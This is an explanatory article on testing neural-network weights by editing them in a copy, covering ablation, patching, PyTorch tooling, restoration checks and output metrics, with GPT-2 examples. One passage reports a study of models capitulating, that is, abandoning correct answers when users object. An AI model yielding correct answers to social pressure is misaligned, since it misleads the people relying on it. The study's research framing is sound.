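# Testing what a neural network's weights do by changing them in a copy

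## What it means to test a weight's causal role

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into numbers that serve as its answer. The function depends on the network's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually and that then stay the same for every input. Large language models have billions of weights. Because an automatic procedure sets them, the people who build a model usually do not know which weights are responsible for a given behaviour.

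A researcher can test what some of a network's weights do by copying the network, changing those weights in the copy and running both versions on the same inputs. If nothing else differs, any difference in the outputs is an effect of the change. A deliberate change like this is called an intervention. An ablation is an intervention that sets part of the network to zero or to some other uninformative value. Patching instead gives the part the value it had in another run or another model. These experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks produce their outputs.

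A forward pass runs a network on an input. Each layer in turn computes new numbers from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. The network then outputs a score for each possible answer (called a logit in language models). The margin is the score of one answer minus the score of its rival, and its sign gives the decision. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero and the decision switches.

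### A network small enough to work out by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that sorts them into class A or class B:

- a = ReLU(w1·x1 − 0.5)
- b = ReLU(w2·x2)
- m = u1·a + u2·b

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are w1 = w2 = 1, u1 = 2 and u2 = −1. The activations are a and b. The answer is A if the margin, m, is above zero, and B otherwise. Since u1 is positive and u2 is negative, a counts towards A and b counts against it.

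At the input (1.5, 1), a is 1 and b is 1, so the margin is 2 − 1 = 1 and the answer is A. Whenever x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is above 0, the margin is 2·x1 − 1 − x2, so the boundary there is the line x2 = 2·x1 − 1. The network answers A below the line and B above it.

Setting u1 to zero in a copy lowers the margin at (1.5, 1) from 1 to −1, so the answer there becomes B. The margin is now −b for every input, which can never be positive, so the copy never answers A. Smaller changes also affect many inputs at once. Lowering u1 from 2 to 1.5 turns the boundary into x2 = 1.5·x1 − 0.75. The answer at (1.5, 1) is still A, with a margin of 0.5, but the answer at (1.5, 1.7) changes from A to B. Changing a weight moves the boundary itself, whereas changing an input only moves one point relative to a fixed boundary. A researcher who checks a weight edit on a single input can therefore miss most of its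 effects.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

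A layer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between positions. Some of its weights determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and others determine what information is carried over. A neuron works within a single position. It multiplies the stream by its input weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a function such as ReLU. It then scales a vector of output weights by the resulting activation and adds the scaled vector to the stream. In the small network, a is a neuron with input weight w1 and output weight u1.

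A last matrix turns the final stream into output scores. Because that step is linear and the stream is a sum, the scores are sums too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* to split each score into one contribution per head and one per block of neurons. The margin splits the same way, as m does into u1·a and u2·b. (Transformers rescale the stream along the way, and the split treats that rescaling as a constant.) These are only the direct contributions. Later layers also take in what a head has added, so measuring its whole effect requires changing the head and running the rest of the network again.

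### Why activity during a behaviour is weak evidence

A neuron can be active when a behaviour occurs and still work against it. At (1.5, 1) the small network answers A while neurons a and b are both exactly 1, so their activations alone don't show which one supports the answer. Setting u2 to zero removes b's contribution. The answer stays at A and the margin rises to 2, which shows that b was reducing the margin for A.

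Two parts may also be active together because both respond to the same input, or a part may carry information that no later part uses. In neuroscience, a correlation with behaviour may also be due to neurons that nobody recorded, as Jones and Kording (2019) point out in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*. Researchers can record everything in an artificial network, which removes that problem but not the others. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), how selectively a neuron responds to one class of images is only weakly related to how much accuracy falls when that neuron is removed, and removing any one neuron usually has little effect.

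The same gap appears in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judge factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They measured the margin, which is the score of "True" minus the score of "False". They started from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property (here truth) off a network's activations. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by how closely each feature lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the margin was to that feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Then they removed features and counted how often the margin changed sign, flipping the answer. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about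 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

When the team chose features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe's own. The features that the probe relied on therefore had some effect on the answer, but the probe's weights alone did not identify the ones that mattered most.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked the gap between what a probe can read from a network's activations and what the network's answer depends on, using six Pythia models at eight stages of training each. From the earliest stage, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, pushing the activations along the probe's direction moved the answer no more than pushing them in a random direction. The five exceptions came early in training, and in four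 of them the push made the answer worse. Xun tried only one simple kind of push, at one place in the network, so a more elaborate one might have worked. Still, the result shows that being able to read information at some place in a network is not enough to conclude that the answer depends on it there.

An intervention can test a part's causal role because the researcher, not the input, sets the part's value. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe observation as a source of hypotheses and intervention as their test. In one example, they ran a sound-classifying network on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of the first block of neurons with its output from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Replacing the output of the second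 or third block also changed the answer.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places these methods on the "ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which ranks causal evidence. Correlations between activations and answers are on the lowest rung, association, while ablation and patching are on the next, intervention. The top rung is for counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Scientists in other fields usually have to infer this, but researchers can compute it for a network because every activation follows from earlier ones by a known formula. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats the network itself as a causal model, in which one can force an activation to any value and compute the effects.

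### Necessary and sufficient

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if supplying it restores the behaviour. Both come in degrees, and Barez and colleagues score them as fractions of the intact network's performance:

- necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated ÷ performance of the intact network)
- sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ performance of the intact network

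In the small network, we can measure performance as the share of inputs originally answered A that still get A after ablation. Ablating a reduces this share to zero, so a's necessity is 1. When b is ablated and only a is active, all of these inputs still get A, so a's sufficiency is also 1. Neuron b scores zero on both. These scores depend on how we measure performance. If we use the margin at (1.5, 1) instead, a's necessity is 1 − (−1 ÷ 1) = 2, which can't be read as a fraction.

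A neuron can also be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. Suppose the network had a second neuron identical to a, with the same output weight. The margin at (1.5, 1) would be 3. Removing either twin would lower it to 1, so the decision would still be A, and only removing both would lower it to −1. Either twin would be enough to produce A, but a researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the decision.

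Sufficiency also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. At (0.5, 1), a is zero and the answer is B. Patching in the value a = 1 from the run on (1.5, 1) gives a margin of 1 and the answer A. At (0.5, 3), the same patch gives a margin of −1 and the answer is still B, because b is now 3 and outweighs a. An experimenter who calls a value sufficient therefore has to state what the rest of the network was doing.

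### The comparison with brain lesions

Neuroscientists met this problem much earlier with brain imaging, which shows which regions are active during a task but not whether the task depends on them. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* calls this weakness the "causality gap". Lesions, or damage to particular places, can close the gap. The classic evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs one ability and spares another, and damage elsewhere does the reverse. The small network has a double dissociation for inputs with x1 above 0.5. Zeroing u1 abolishes the A answers and leaves the B answers unchanged, while zeroing u2 does the opposite.

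However, lesion studies in people have serious limits, which *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes. Every brain is unique, and the damage from a stroke or injury seldom matches the borders of the region a researcher wants to study. The damage is usually permanent, and researchers often test patients weeks or years later, when the brain may have reorganised itself in response. Experimenters can inactivate a region temporarily, by cooling it or injecting drugs in animals, or with magnetic stimulation in humans, but the results do not always match those of permanent damage. For example, permanent damage to the frontal eye fields, a region involved in eye movements, impairs people's ability to hold back an eye movement, whereas magnetic stimulation of the same region improved it.

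Editing a network avoids most of the problems of studying brain lesions. A researcher can copy the network exactly, change as little as a single weight, give the original and the copy the same input, and then discard the copy. With a patient, there is no way to observe the same brain at the same moment without the lesion. A brain can also readjust in the weeks after a lesion, whereas a network's remaining weights stay fixed after an edit unless someone trains it again. Later layers may well respond differently within the same forward pass, however.

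Ablation shares one limit with lesions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) stresses that an ablation removes a part from a network that was trained with that part in place. It can show that this network relies on a neuron, but not that a network needs such a neuron to do the task. Testing that requires intervening on training. Leavitt and Morcos penalised networks for developing neurons selective for one class, and found that networks did not need to learn such selectivity and that it sometimes did harm.

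### Three different questions about a weight

"Which weights are responsible for this behaviour?" can mean at least three things: which weights the behaviour needs, which weights would change the behaviour if altered, or which weights training moved to produce it. The first two questions have different answers in the small network at (1.5, 1).

| Weight | Trained value | Margin with the weight at zero | Does answer A need it? | An alteration that gives B |
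|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | −1 | yes | 0.5 (margin −0.5) |
| u1 | 2 | −1 | yes | 0.5 (margin −0.5) |
| w2 | 1 | 2 | no | 3 (margin −1) |
| u2 | −1 | 2 | no | −3 (margin −1) |

The answer needs only two of the four weights, but changing any of the four can overturn it. Gradients give a quick estimate of how strongly each weight affects the answer, and one can also search for the smallest change that overturns it. The finished weights alone can't show which weights training changed to produce the behaviour, because that also depends on their starting values. If u2 had started at 0 and the other three weights at their present values, training would have changed only u2, which is not needed for answer A at this input.

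In large models also, finding the layers that carry a fact doesn't show which layers are best to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly. They garbled the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restored the activations of a few layers from a clean run, and measured how far this brought back the right answer. This indicated which layers carried the fact. Then they edited weights at various layers to replace the fact with a false one. If facts were easiest to change in the layers that carry them, the two results should have been correlated. At most layers the correlation was close to zero, and at layer 6, where such edits are usually made, it was slightly negative. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the restoration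 results raised that to 94.8%.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) took a model with 1,024 attention heads, chose the 16 from which a probe could best read truthfulness, and searched for the best possible edit at those heads. That edit made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as training across all the heads did. The best edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often did too, and editing just one head worked as well for five of the 24 heads they tried. A successful edit therefore shows that the behaviour can be changed from a certain place, but it provides very little evidence about whether the unedited network depended on that place.

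How much training changes a layer's weights may not show how much that layer contributes to a change in behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a 64-layer model trained from the same starting point to write programs. One was rewarded only if its programs passed all tests, including large ones that demand speed, while the other needed to pass only small tests. The second wrote more programs that ran out of time. The difference between the two sets of weights was spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63. But when the researchers built hybrids with some layers from each copy, swapping the first 16 or the last 16 layers had little effect. Swapping the middle 32 transferred the whole difference in behaviour, and layers 24 to 31 alone accounted for about half of it.

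## Copying a model and making changes that can be undone

To compare an edited network with its original, a researcher has to keep the trained weights intact or be able to restore them exactly. The table lists five ways to do this. Its figures are for a language model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or 16 GB in total.

| Method | Extra memory | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Full second copy | 16 GB | The model is small, or most of its weights change |
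| Saving the altered values and writing them back | About 0.5 MB for 80,000 weights | A few weights change, one edit at a time |
| Running the model with substituted weights | 34 MB per 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Whole matrices change, or there are many versions to compare |
| Hooks that change activations | Only the activations to insert | The question is about a head, neuron or layer |
| A separate low-rank or sparse difference | 16 KB for a rank-one change to one such matrix | The edit has to go on and off repeatedly, or the weights are quantised |

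### How each method works

Most researchers run neural networks in PyTorch, a Python library. A PyTorch network is made of modules, which hold the weights. Some modules also hold buffers, which are numbers that gradient training does not adjust, such as running averages.

Python's `copy.deepcopy` duplicates a module with all its weights and buffers, so the original and the copy can run side by side. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million weights at 4 bytes each, a second copy takes only 0.5 GB, so there is little reason to use a more complicated method. Two copies of the 8-billion-weight model need 32 GB, which is more than many graphics cards hold. In that case, the researcher can run the original on every input, store its scores, edit the weights in place, and later reload the model from disk to restore the original weights.

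Saving only the altered values is much cheaper. Each changed weight needs 2 bytes for its old value and 4 bytes for its position in the matrix, so 80,000 of them take 480,000 bytes, or about half a megabyte. (PyTorch normally uses 8 bytes for a position, which raises the total to 800,000.) PyTorch can fetch a weight matrix by name, and the whole procedure takes a few lines:

```python
W = model.get_parameter("model.layers.5.mlp.up_proj.weight")
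with torch.no_grad():
    saved = W[rows, cols].clone()
    try:
        W[rows, cols] = 0
        edited_output = model(**inputs)
    finally:
        W[rows, cols] = saved
```

The `finally` block writes the old values back even if the run crashes. The drawback is that only one version of the model exists at a time.

PyTorch's *torch.func.functional_call* runs a module with replacement weights from a dictionary and leaves the module's own weights unchanged. Any weight missing from the dictionary keeps its usual value, so testing a new version of one matrix needs extra memory for only that matrix. By default, a name in the dictionary that matches nothing in the model doesn't cause an error, so a misspelt name can leave the original weight in use and the edit will seem to have no effect. Setting `strict=True` makes an unexpected name an error, but the dictionary must then list every weight.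 *torch.nn.utils.stateless.functional_call* is an older version of the same function, which the developers deprecated in PyTorch 2.0 and plan to remove.

A hook is code that PyTorch runs whenever a particular module runs. A pre-hook can change the module's input before the module runs its computation, and a forward hook can replace its output. The weights stay the same, so only the hook has to be undone. Registering a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` removes the hook. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook that alters a module's input has no effect on that module's computation, which has already finished.

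Zeroing an activation needs almost no memory, but patching requires stored values from another run. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, one layer's values take 8 MB at 2 bytes each, and the values for 32 layers take 262 MB.

An edit can also remain separate from the matrix it modifies. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million entries. In a rank-one change to it, every row is a multiple of the same vector, so two vectors of 4,096 numbers, u and v, describe the change completely. That is 8,192 numbers. For an input x, the module then computes

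y = Wx + s·u(v·x)

where v·x is a single number and s is a switch. Setting s to 1 applies the edit, and setting it to 0 removes it. LoRA, a common method for training large models cheaply, adds a few such terms to a matrix and trains only those. As the tutorial for blox, a small neural-network library, points out, users can add or remove them without changing the base model.

Zeroing all the input weights of one neuron is a rank-one change, because it clears a single row of the matrix. The vector u is 1 at that neuron and 0 elsewhere, and v is minus the row. Zeroing thousands of scattered weights usually has a much higher rank, so that change is better stored as a sparse list of positions and differences.

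### What the current tools support

Three libraries make hooks easier to use. TransformerLens names each activation in a language model, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` for the outputs of the attention heads in layer 5. In TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a two-line function zeroes the output of head 3 in layer 5. The command `run_with_hooks` attaches the function for a single run and then removes it, and `run_with_cache` stores all of a run's activations or only those the user selects.

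*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced support for 48 model architectures and about 9,000 models. When that version came out in April 2026, the developers still had to document and test loading quantised models and models spread over several devices.

*nnsight* lets researchers read and change a model's internal values in ordinary Python code, without registering hooks themselves. It comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs large models for researchers. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, works with any PyTorch model, and the same code can run on the user's computer or on NDIF's servers. The `edit` command makes a change persist over many runs. An NDIF example for the earlier version 0.6.2 uses it to create an edited GPT-2 whose first layer always outputs zeros. The example then runs both the edited and original models and checks that only the edited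 one outputs all zeros at that layer.

pyvene also works with any PyTorch model. It stores each intervention as a dictionary, which researchers can save and share without sharing the model. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, dates its version 0.1.8 to May 2025. In one example, Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, zeroed an activation in GPT-2 and had the library return the original output together with the changed one. The library can also intervene at a single time step of a recurrent network, which runs the same module once per step. An ordinary PyTorch hook has no record of which step it is in.

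All three are mainly for changing activations, although NDIF also gives access to a model's weights. PyTorch alone is usually enough for editing weights.

The tool that loads a model may change its weights. TransformerLens did this by default before version 3. One step folded the scaling factors of each normalisation layer into the next weight matrix. If a scaling factor is 2 and the next weight is 3, folding replaces them with 1 and 6. Their product is the same, but adding 0.1 to the weight now changes the result by 0.1 times the input instead of 0.2 times. Another step shifted all output scores by the same amount, which changes the raw scores but not the differences between them. Version 3 keeps the published weights unless the user asks for this processing. The original and the copy should always be loaded with the same tool and settings.

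### Copies that share memory

In Python, the line `edited = model` creates a second name for the same network, so `edited` and `model` give identical outputs even after an edit. Suppose a researcher "copies" the small network from the previous section this way and sets u1 to zero. The edit lowers the margin at (1.5, 1) from 1 to −1, but the margin is now −1 under both names, so comparing them makes it look as if u1 has no effect.

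PyTorch's `state_dict`, a dictionary of a model's weights and buffers, can cause the same problem. In the PyTorch forum thread *State dictonary holds references to internal state of network*, a developer describes saving this dictionary in memory and later loading it back. Loading it had no effect because the dictionary pointed to the live weights and had changed along with them. Cloning each entry fixes this but uses more memory, which is why PyTorch does not do it by default.

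Many language models are designed with tied weights, meaning that they use one matrix in memory both to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute the output scores. In GPT-2, for example, Wu computes the output scores by multiplying the final activations by the input matrix. If a researcher zeroes the row for "Paris" to see how the model handles that word in a prompt, the model's score for "Paris" as an answer also becomes zero, even on prompts that do not contain the word. A changed score on such prompts is therefore a sign of tied weights. To edit only one of the two uses, the researcher has to give it a separate copy of the matrix, which takes 154 MB for the smallest GPT-2.

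When `functional_call` replaces one of two tied weights, it replaces the other too by default. In an example from PyTorch, a module adds two tied weights, both equal to 1, to its input, so an input of 0 gives 2. Replacing one weight with 0 gives an output of 0, because the function replaces both. With `tie_weights=False`, it replaces only the named weight, and the output is 1.

Tied weights can also cancel an edit. The state dictionary lists a tied matrix under two names. If a researcher clones all the entries, edits one of these two and loads everything back, the unedited entry may overwrite the edited one.

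### Hooks and statistics that carry over

A hook that stays attached affects every later run. Suppose a researcher zeroes the heads of a layer one at a time but never removes the hooks. The second run then has two heads missing and the third has three, so the later heads seem more important than they are. When this happens, the supposedly unedited model gives different scores after the experiment than before it. In TransformerLens, hooks added with `add_hook` stay attached until the user calls `remove_all_hook_fns`, which removes permanent hooks only if the user passes `including_permanent=True`. `deepcopy` also copies any hooks on the model, so it is best to remove them first.

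The opposite error is a hook that never runs. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains that the code for running hooks is part of the call `model(x)`, not of the model's `forward` function. Calling `model.forward(x)` directly therefore skips the top-level module's hooks, and PyTorch gives no warning.

Buffers can change even when nobody edits the model. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, rescales activations using their average and spread. In training mode, it also updates a stored average on each forward pass, by default to 90% of the old value plus 10% of the current batch's average. This makes the model's outputs drift even though its weights stay the same. Calling `model.eval()` before the experiment stops the updates and turns off dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training. Most language models use normalisation that stores no running averages.

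If a model updates its weights or buffers in place while it runs, PyTorch's `functional_call` writes those updates into the dictionary that the user supplied. This protects the original model only if the dictionary contains copies of both the weights and the buffers.

### Rounding and quantised weights

Subtracting a change may not undo it, because of rounding. Many large models store their weights in bfloat16, a 2-byte format with only two to three significant decimal digits. The nearest values to 1.0 that it can store are about 0.9961 and 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.0 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1.0, so the edit does nothing. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961, leaving the weight 0.4% smaller than it was originally. Saving the original value and writing it back avoids this, as does keeping the change separate from the weight matrix.

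The same rounding can erase a small edit, and the researcher may then conclude that the model is insensitive to a weight that never changed. The researcher can detect this by counting how many stored values differ after the edit.

Quantised models store weights even more coarsely, as small whole numbers that share a scale within each block. Suppose a block uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and a scale of 0.1. Changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.34 has no effect, because the new value rounds back to 0.3. Changing a weight to 2.1 requires a scale of 0.3 for the whole block, so a neighbouring weight of 0.5 becomes 0.6 and one of 0.1 becomes zero. Comparing the whole block before and after the edit would show these unintended changes.

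One remedy is to convert the quantised weights back to an ordinary 16-bit format and run both the original and the edited version in that format. For the 8-billion-weight model, this raises the memory needed from about 4 GB to 16 GB. Storing the edit as a low-rank or sparse difference, separate from the quantised matrix, takes far less memory.

### Measuring the noise

The same model can give slightly different scores on the same input, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to 1.0 twice gives 1.0, because each sum rounds back to 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1.0 gives 1.0078. Graphics cards usually add up long sums in a more precise format, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

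In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They always took the token with the highest score, yet got 80 different answers. All 80 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight gave it as New York City.

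The main cause was that the order of the additions depended on the batch size, the number of requests the server processed together. The team rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were then the same.

Before editing the model, a researcher should run it several times and record how much the margin varies. These runs should use the same machine, software and batch sizes as the experiment. With a fixed batch and the same software, repeated runs are often identical to the last bit. If the margin does vary by 0.02 between runs, a single difference of 0.01 after an edit is not evidence of an effect. Comparing scores is also safer than comparing generated text, because one changed token can alter everything after it.

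### Checking the edit and the restoration

An edit that changes nothing should leave every output the same, apart from noise already measured. To test this, a researcher can run the full procedure with a replacement equal to the original value, a hook that returns its activation unchanged, or a low-rank difference with s set to 0. A larger difference in the outputs means something else about the run has changed. For example, fast attention code often doesn't store the attention weights, so a tool that exposes them may switch to slower code that adds numbers in a different order. The fair baseline is then the original model running on the same slower code.

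This check cannot detect an edit that never takes effect, such as one made under a misspelt name or with a hook that does not run. To catch these failures, a researcher can make a large edit, such as zeroing a whole layer, which should change the copy's scores a great deal and leave the original's unchanged.

After the experiment, the researcher has to confirm that the weights are back to their original values. Comparing outputs can miss a wrong weight, because it may not affect the outputs for the inputs tested. If w1 in the small network stays at 1.2 instead of returning to 1, the margin at (0.4, 1) is still −1, because neuron a is inactive there at both values of w1.

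A hash is a better test of whether the weights have been restored. A function such as SHA-256 turns any sequence of bytes into a short code, and changing even one bit almost certainly produces a different code. The researcher hashes each weight matrix and buffer before the edit, while the edit is in place, and after the restoration. The hash of an edited matrix should differ from the original while the edit is in place, and all hashes should match the originals after the restoration. Hashing each matrix separately also shows which one was not restored. Hooks do not affect the hashes because they are not part of the weights, so the researcher still needs to run the unedited model one last time to check that no hooks remain attached.

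## Choosing a measurement and fair comparisons

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2), so an edited copy differs from the original in thousands of numbers. A researcher has to decide which difference will count as an effect before running the experiment, because someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can often find one that shows an effect. For example, the claim "this head matters for choosing the right name" can be tested as "on these 200 sentences, removing this head lowers the margin for the right name by more than removing other heads does".

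The definition of the behaviour can change the result. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. When they counted only switches to a wrong answer, plain objections affected Qwen2.5-1.5B more than emotional ones. When they also counted replies that committed to no answer, emotional objections seemed to have more effect, but that difference could have been due to chance.

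### What each measure misses

In a common test, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". The table shows invented results for removing three different heads.

| | Original | Head favouring "Mary" removed | Head boosting all names removed | Head favouring "John" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
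| Probability of "John" | 30% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| All other tokens together | 10% | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| Top answer | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Margin | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.51 | −0.69 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

All logarithms here are natural, and their unit is the nat. The margin between two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the average margin on sentences like this one was about 3.5 nats. At that margin, the right name is about 33 (e^3.5) times as probable as the wrong one.

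Accuracy is the same in every column because "Mary" is always the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that accuracy can mislead in two ways. If several heads each contribute a little, removing any one may change no answers, so they all look unimportant. Or one head among many may happen to push the score past the threshold and look like the only one that matters. Accuracy also stays the same if an edit corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore counts "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

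These problems are worst when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that gets everything wrong cannot score any lower. Near 100%, the margins may be large enough to shrink a lot before any answer changes. For example, lowering u1 to 1.5 in the small network halved the margin at (1.5, 1) without changing the answer.

The margin shows these partial effects. It is also unaffected by a head that boosts all names equally, which is useful if the question is how the model chooses between the two names. But a margin can rise because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost. Suppose the model scores "John" well above "Mary" on some input, and a researcher patches in values to bring back "Mary". A patch that just breaks the model pulls all scores closer together, so the margin rises from a negative number towards zero and the patch seems to work. Looking at the two scores separately reveals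 this.

The log-probability of the right answer falls when the head that boosts all names is removed, but it doesn't show whether probability moved from "Mary" to "John" or to unrelated words. It also can't exceed zero, so it hardly changes once the model gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

Plain probability is harder to interpret because the same change in the margin can affect it very differently. With only two possible answers, raising the margin from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 only raises it from 98.2% to 99.8%. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide an effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small, which has two heads known to make the right name less likely. They changed the second "John" in such sentences to "Mary", which lowered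 the average probability of the answer "Mary" to 3%, and then restored heads one at a time from the unchanged sentence. Restoring either of the two heads should lower that probability further, but by at most the remaining 3 percentage points. They counted a fall of about 2.7 points or more as a detection, so they missed one of the two heads, which caused a fall of 2.2 points. They found both when they used the margin, which has no lower limit.

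KL divergence compares the whole output. If p is a token's probability in the original and q its probability in the copy, KL is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all tokens. It needs no right answer, so *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses it for open-ended prompts. But it doesn't show whether a change helped or hurt. In the table, removing the head that favours "Mary" gives almost the same KL as removing the one that favours "John", though one hurts the answer and the other helps. KL also gives little weight to unlikely tokens, as *Copy Suppression* (2023) points out. If the right token falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, its log-probability drops by 2.3 nats, but KL is only about 0.001 if the other tokens keep their proportions.

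KL is also an imperfect guide to how many decisions change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. Within a single model and collection of texts, the share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly with the square root of KL. But the same KL could mean up to four times as many changes for another model or collection. A top token changes only if its margin was small to begin with, and a few tokens with very large divergences can raise the average KL without changing many decisions. When pairs of copies were compared across models and texts, the copy with more changed decisions had the lower KL in 11% of pairs. It had the lower total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, in only 1%.

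Measures of general quality can miss specific damage. Perplexity, for example, is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. The resulting model had a lower perplexity (74.6) than one that had lost random heads (140.1). Yet on sentences like the one about John and Mary, it chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, while guessing between the two names would give 50%.

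Once the model has run, computing several measures takes very little extra computation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording many of them, and when the measures disagree, they trust the margin most. Even so, a single measure may miss some of the heads involved. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on this same name task in which each combination of patching method and measure found a different, incomplete set of heads.

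### Why zeroing part of a block's output does not remove a head

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how much these choices matter in one small experiment. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. To remove a head, one has to know where its output is still separate from the others. In each layer, the attention block does the following at every position:

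1. Each of the 12 heads computes 64 numbers.
2. The block puts them side by side in a vector of 768 numbers, of which the first 64 belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on.
3. It multiplies this vector by a 768 × 768 matrix, the output projection. Each resulting number is a weighted sum of all 768, so every head can contribute to it.
4. It returns the result, which the model adds to the residual stream.

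A hook on the whole block receives the result of step 4. This vector also has 768 numbers, but the first 64 no longer belong only to head 0. Zeroing them removes a bit of every head's contribution and leaves most of head 0's in place.

An example with two heads shows the difference. Suppose the heads compute h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, and the projection returns h1 + 2·h2 = 5 and h1 − h2 = 2. Zeroing the projection's first output gives (0, 2), but head 1 still contributes 3 to the second number. Zeroing h1 before the projection gives (2, −1), which is what head 2 produces alone.

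The correct place is therefore the input to the projection. In the usual Hugging Face version of GPT-2, a pre-hook can do this:

```python
def remove_head(module, args):
    z = args[0].clone()
    z[..., 64 * head : 64 * (head + 1)] = 0
    return (z,)

proj = model.transformer.h[layer].attn.c_proj
handle = proj.register_forward_pre_hook(remove_head)
```

Huang found the wrong version in existing code, and nothing in the code's output would have revealed the mistake. When Huang measured the effect of all 144 heads with the wrong and correct versions, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The study's code now includes tests that the hook zeroes only the requested slice and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

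### Choosing heads on one set of examples and testing them on another

In Huang's main task, copying, GPT-2 small read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to give the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. The model got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% of the sums, so accuracy was close to useless for both. Huang instead used the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for sums. An average of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%, so the log-probability could still fall a lot on copying even though nearly every answer was right.

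Huang used 100 of the 200 copying examples to choose heads and kept the other 100 for testing. This split matters because the heads that rank highest do so partly by luck. Suppose none of the 144 heads had any effect, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five highest heads would still average about 0.11 nats on the examples used to choose them, but close to zero on new examples.

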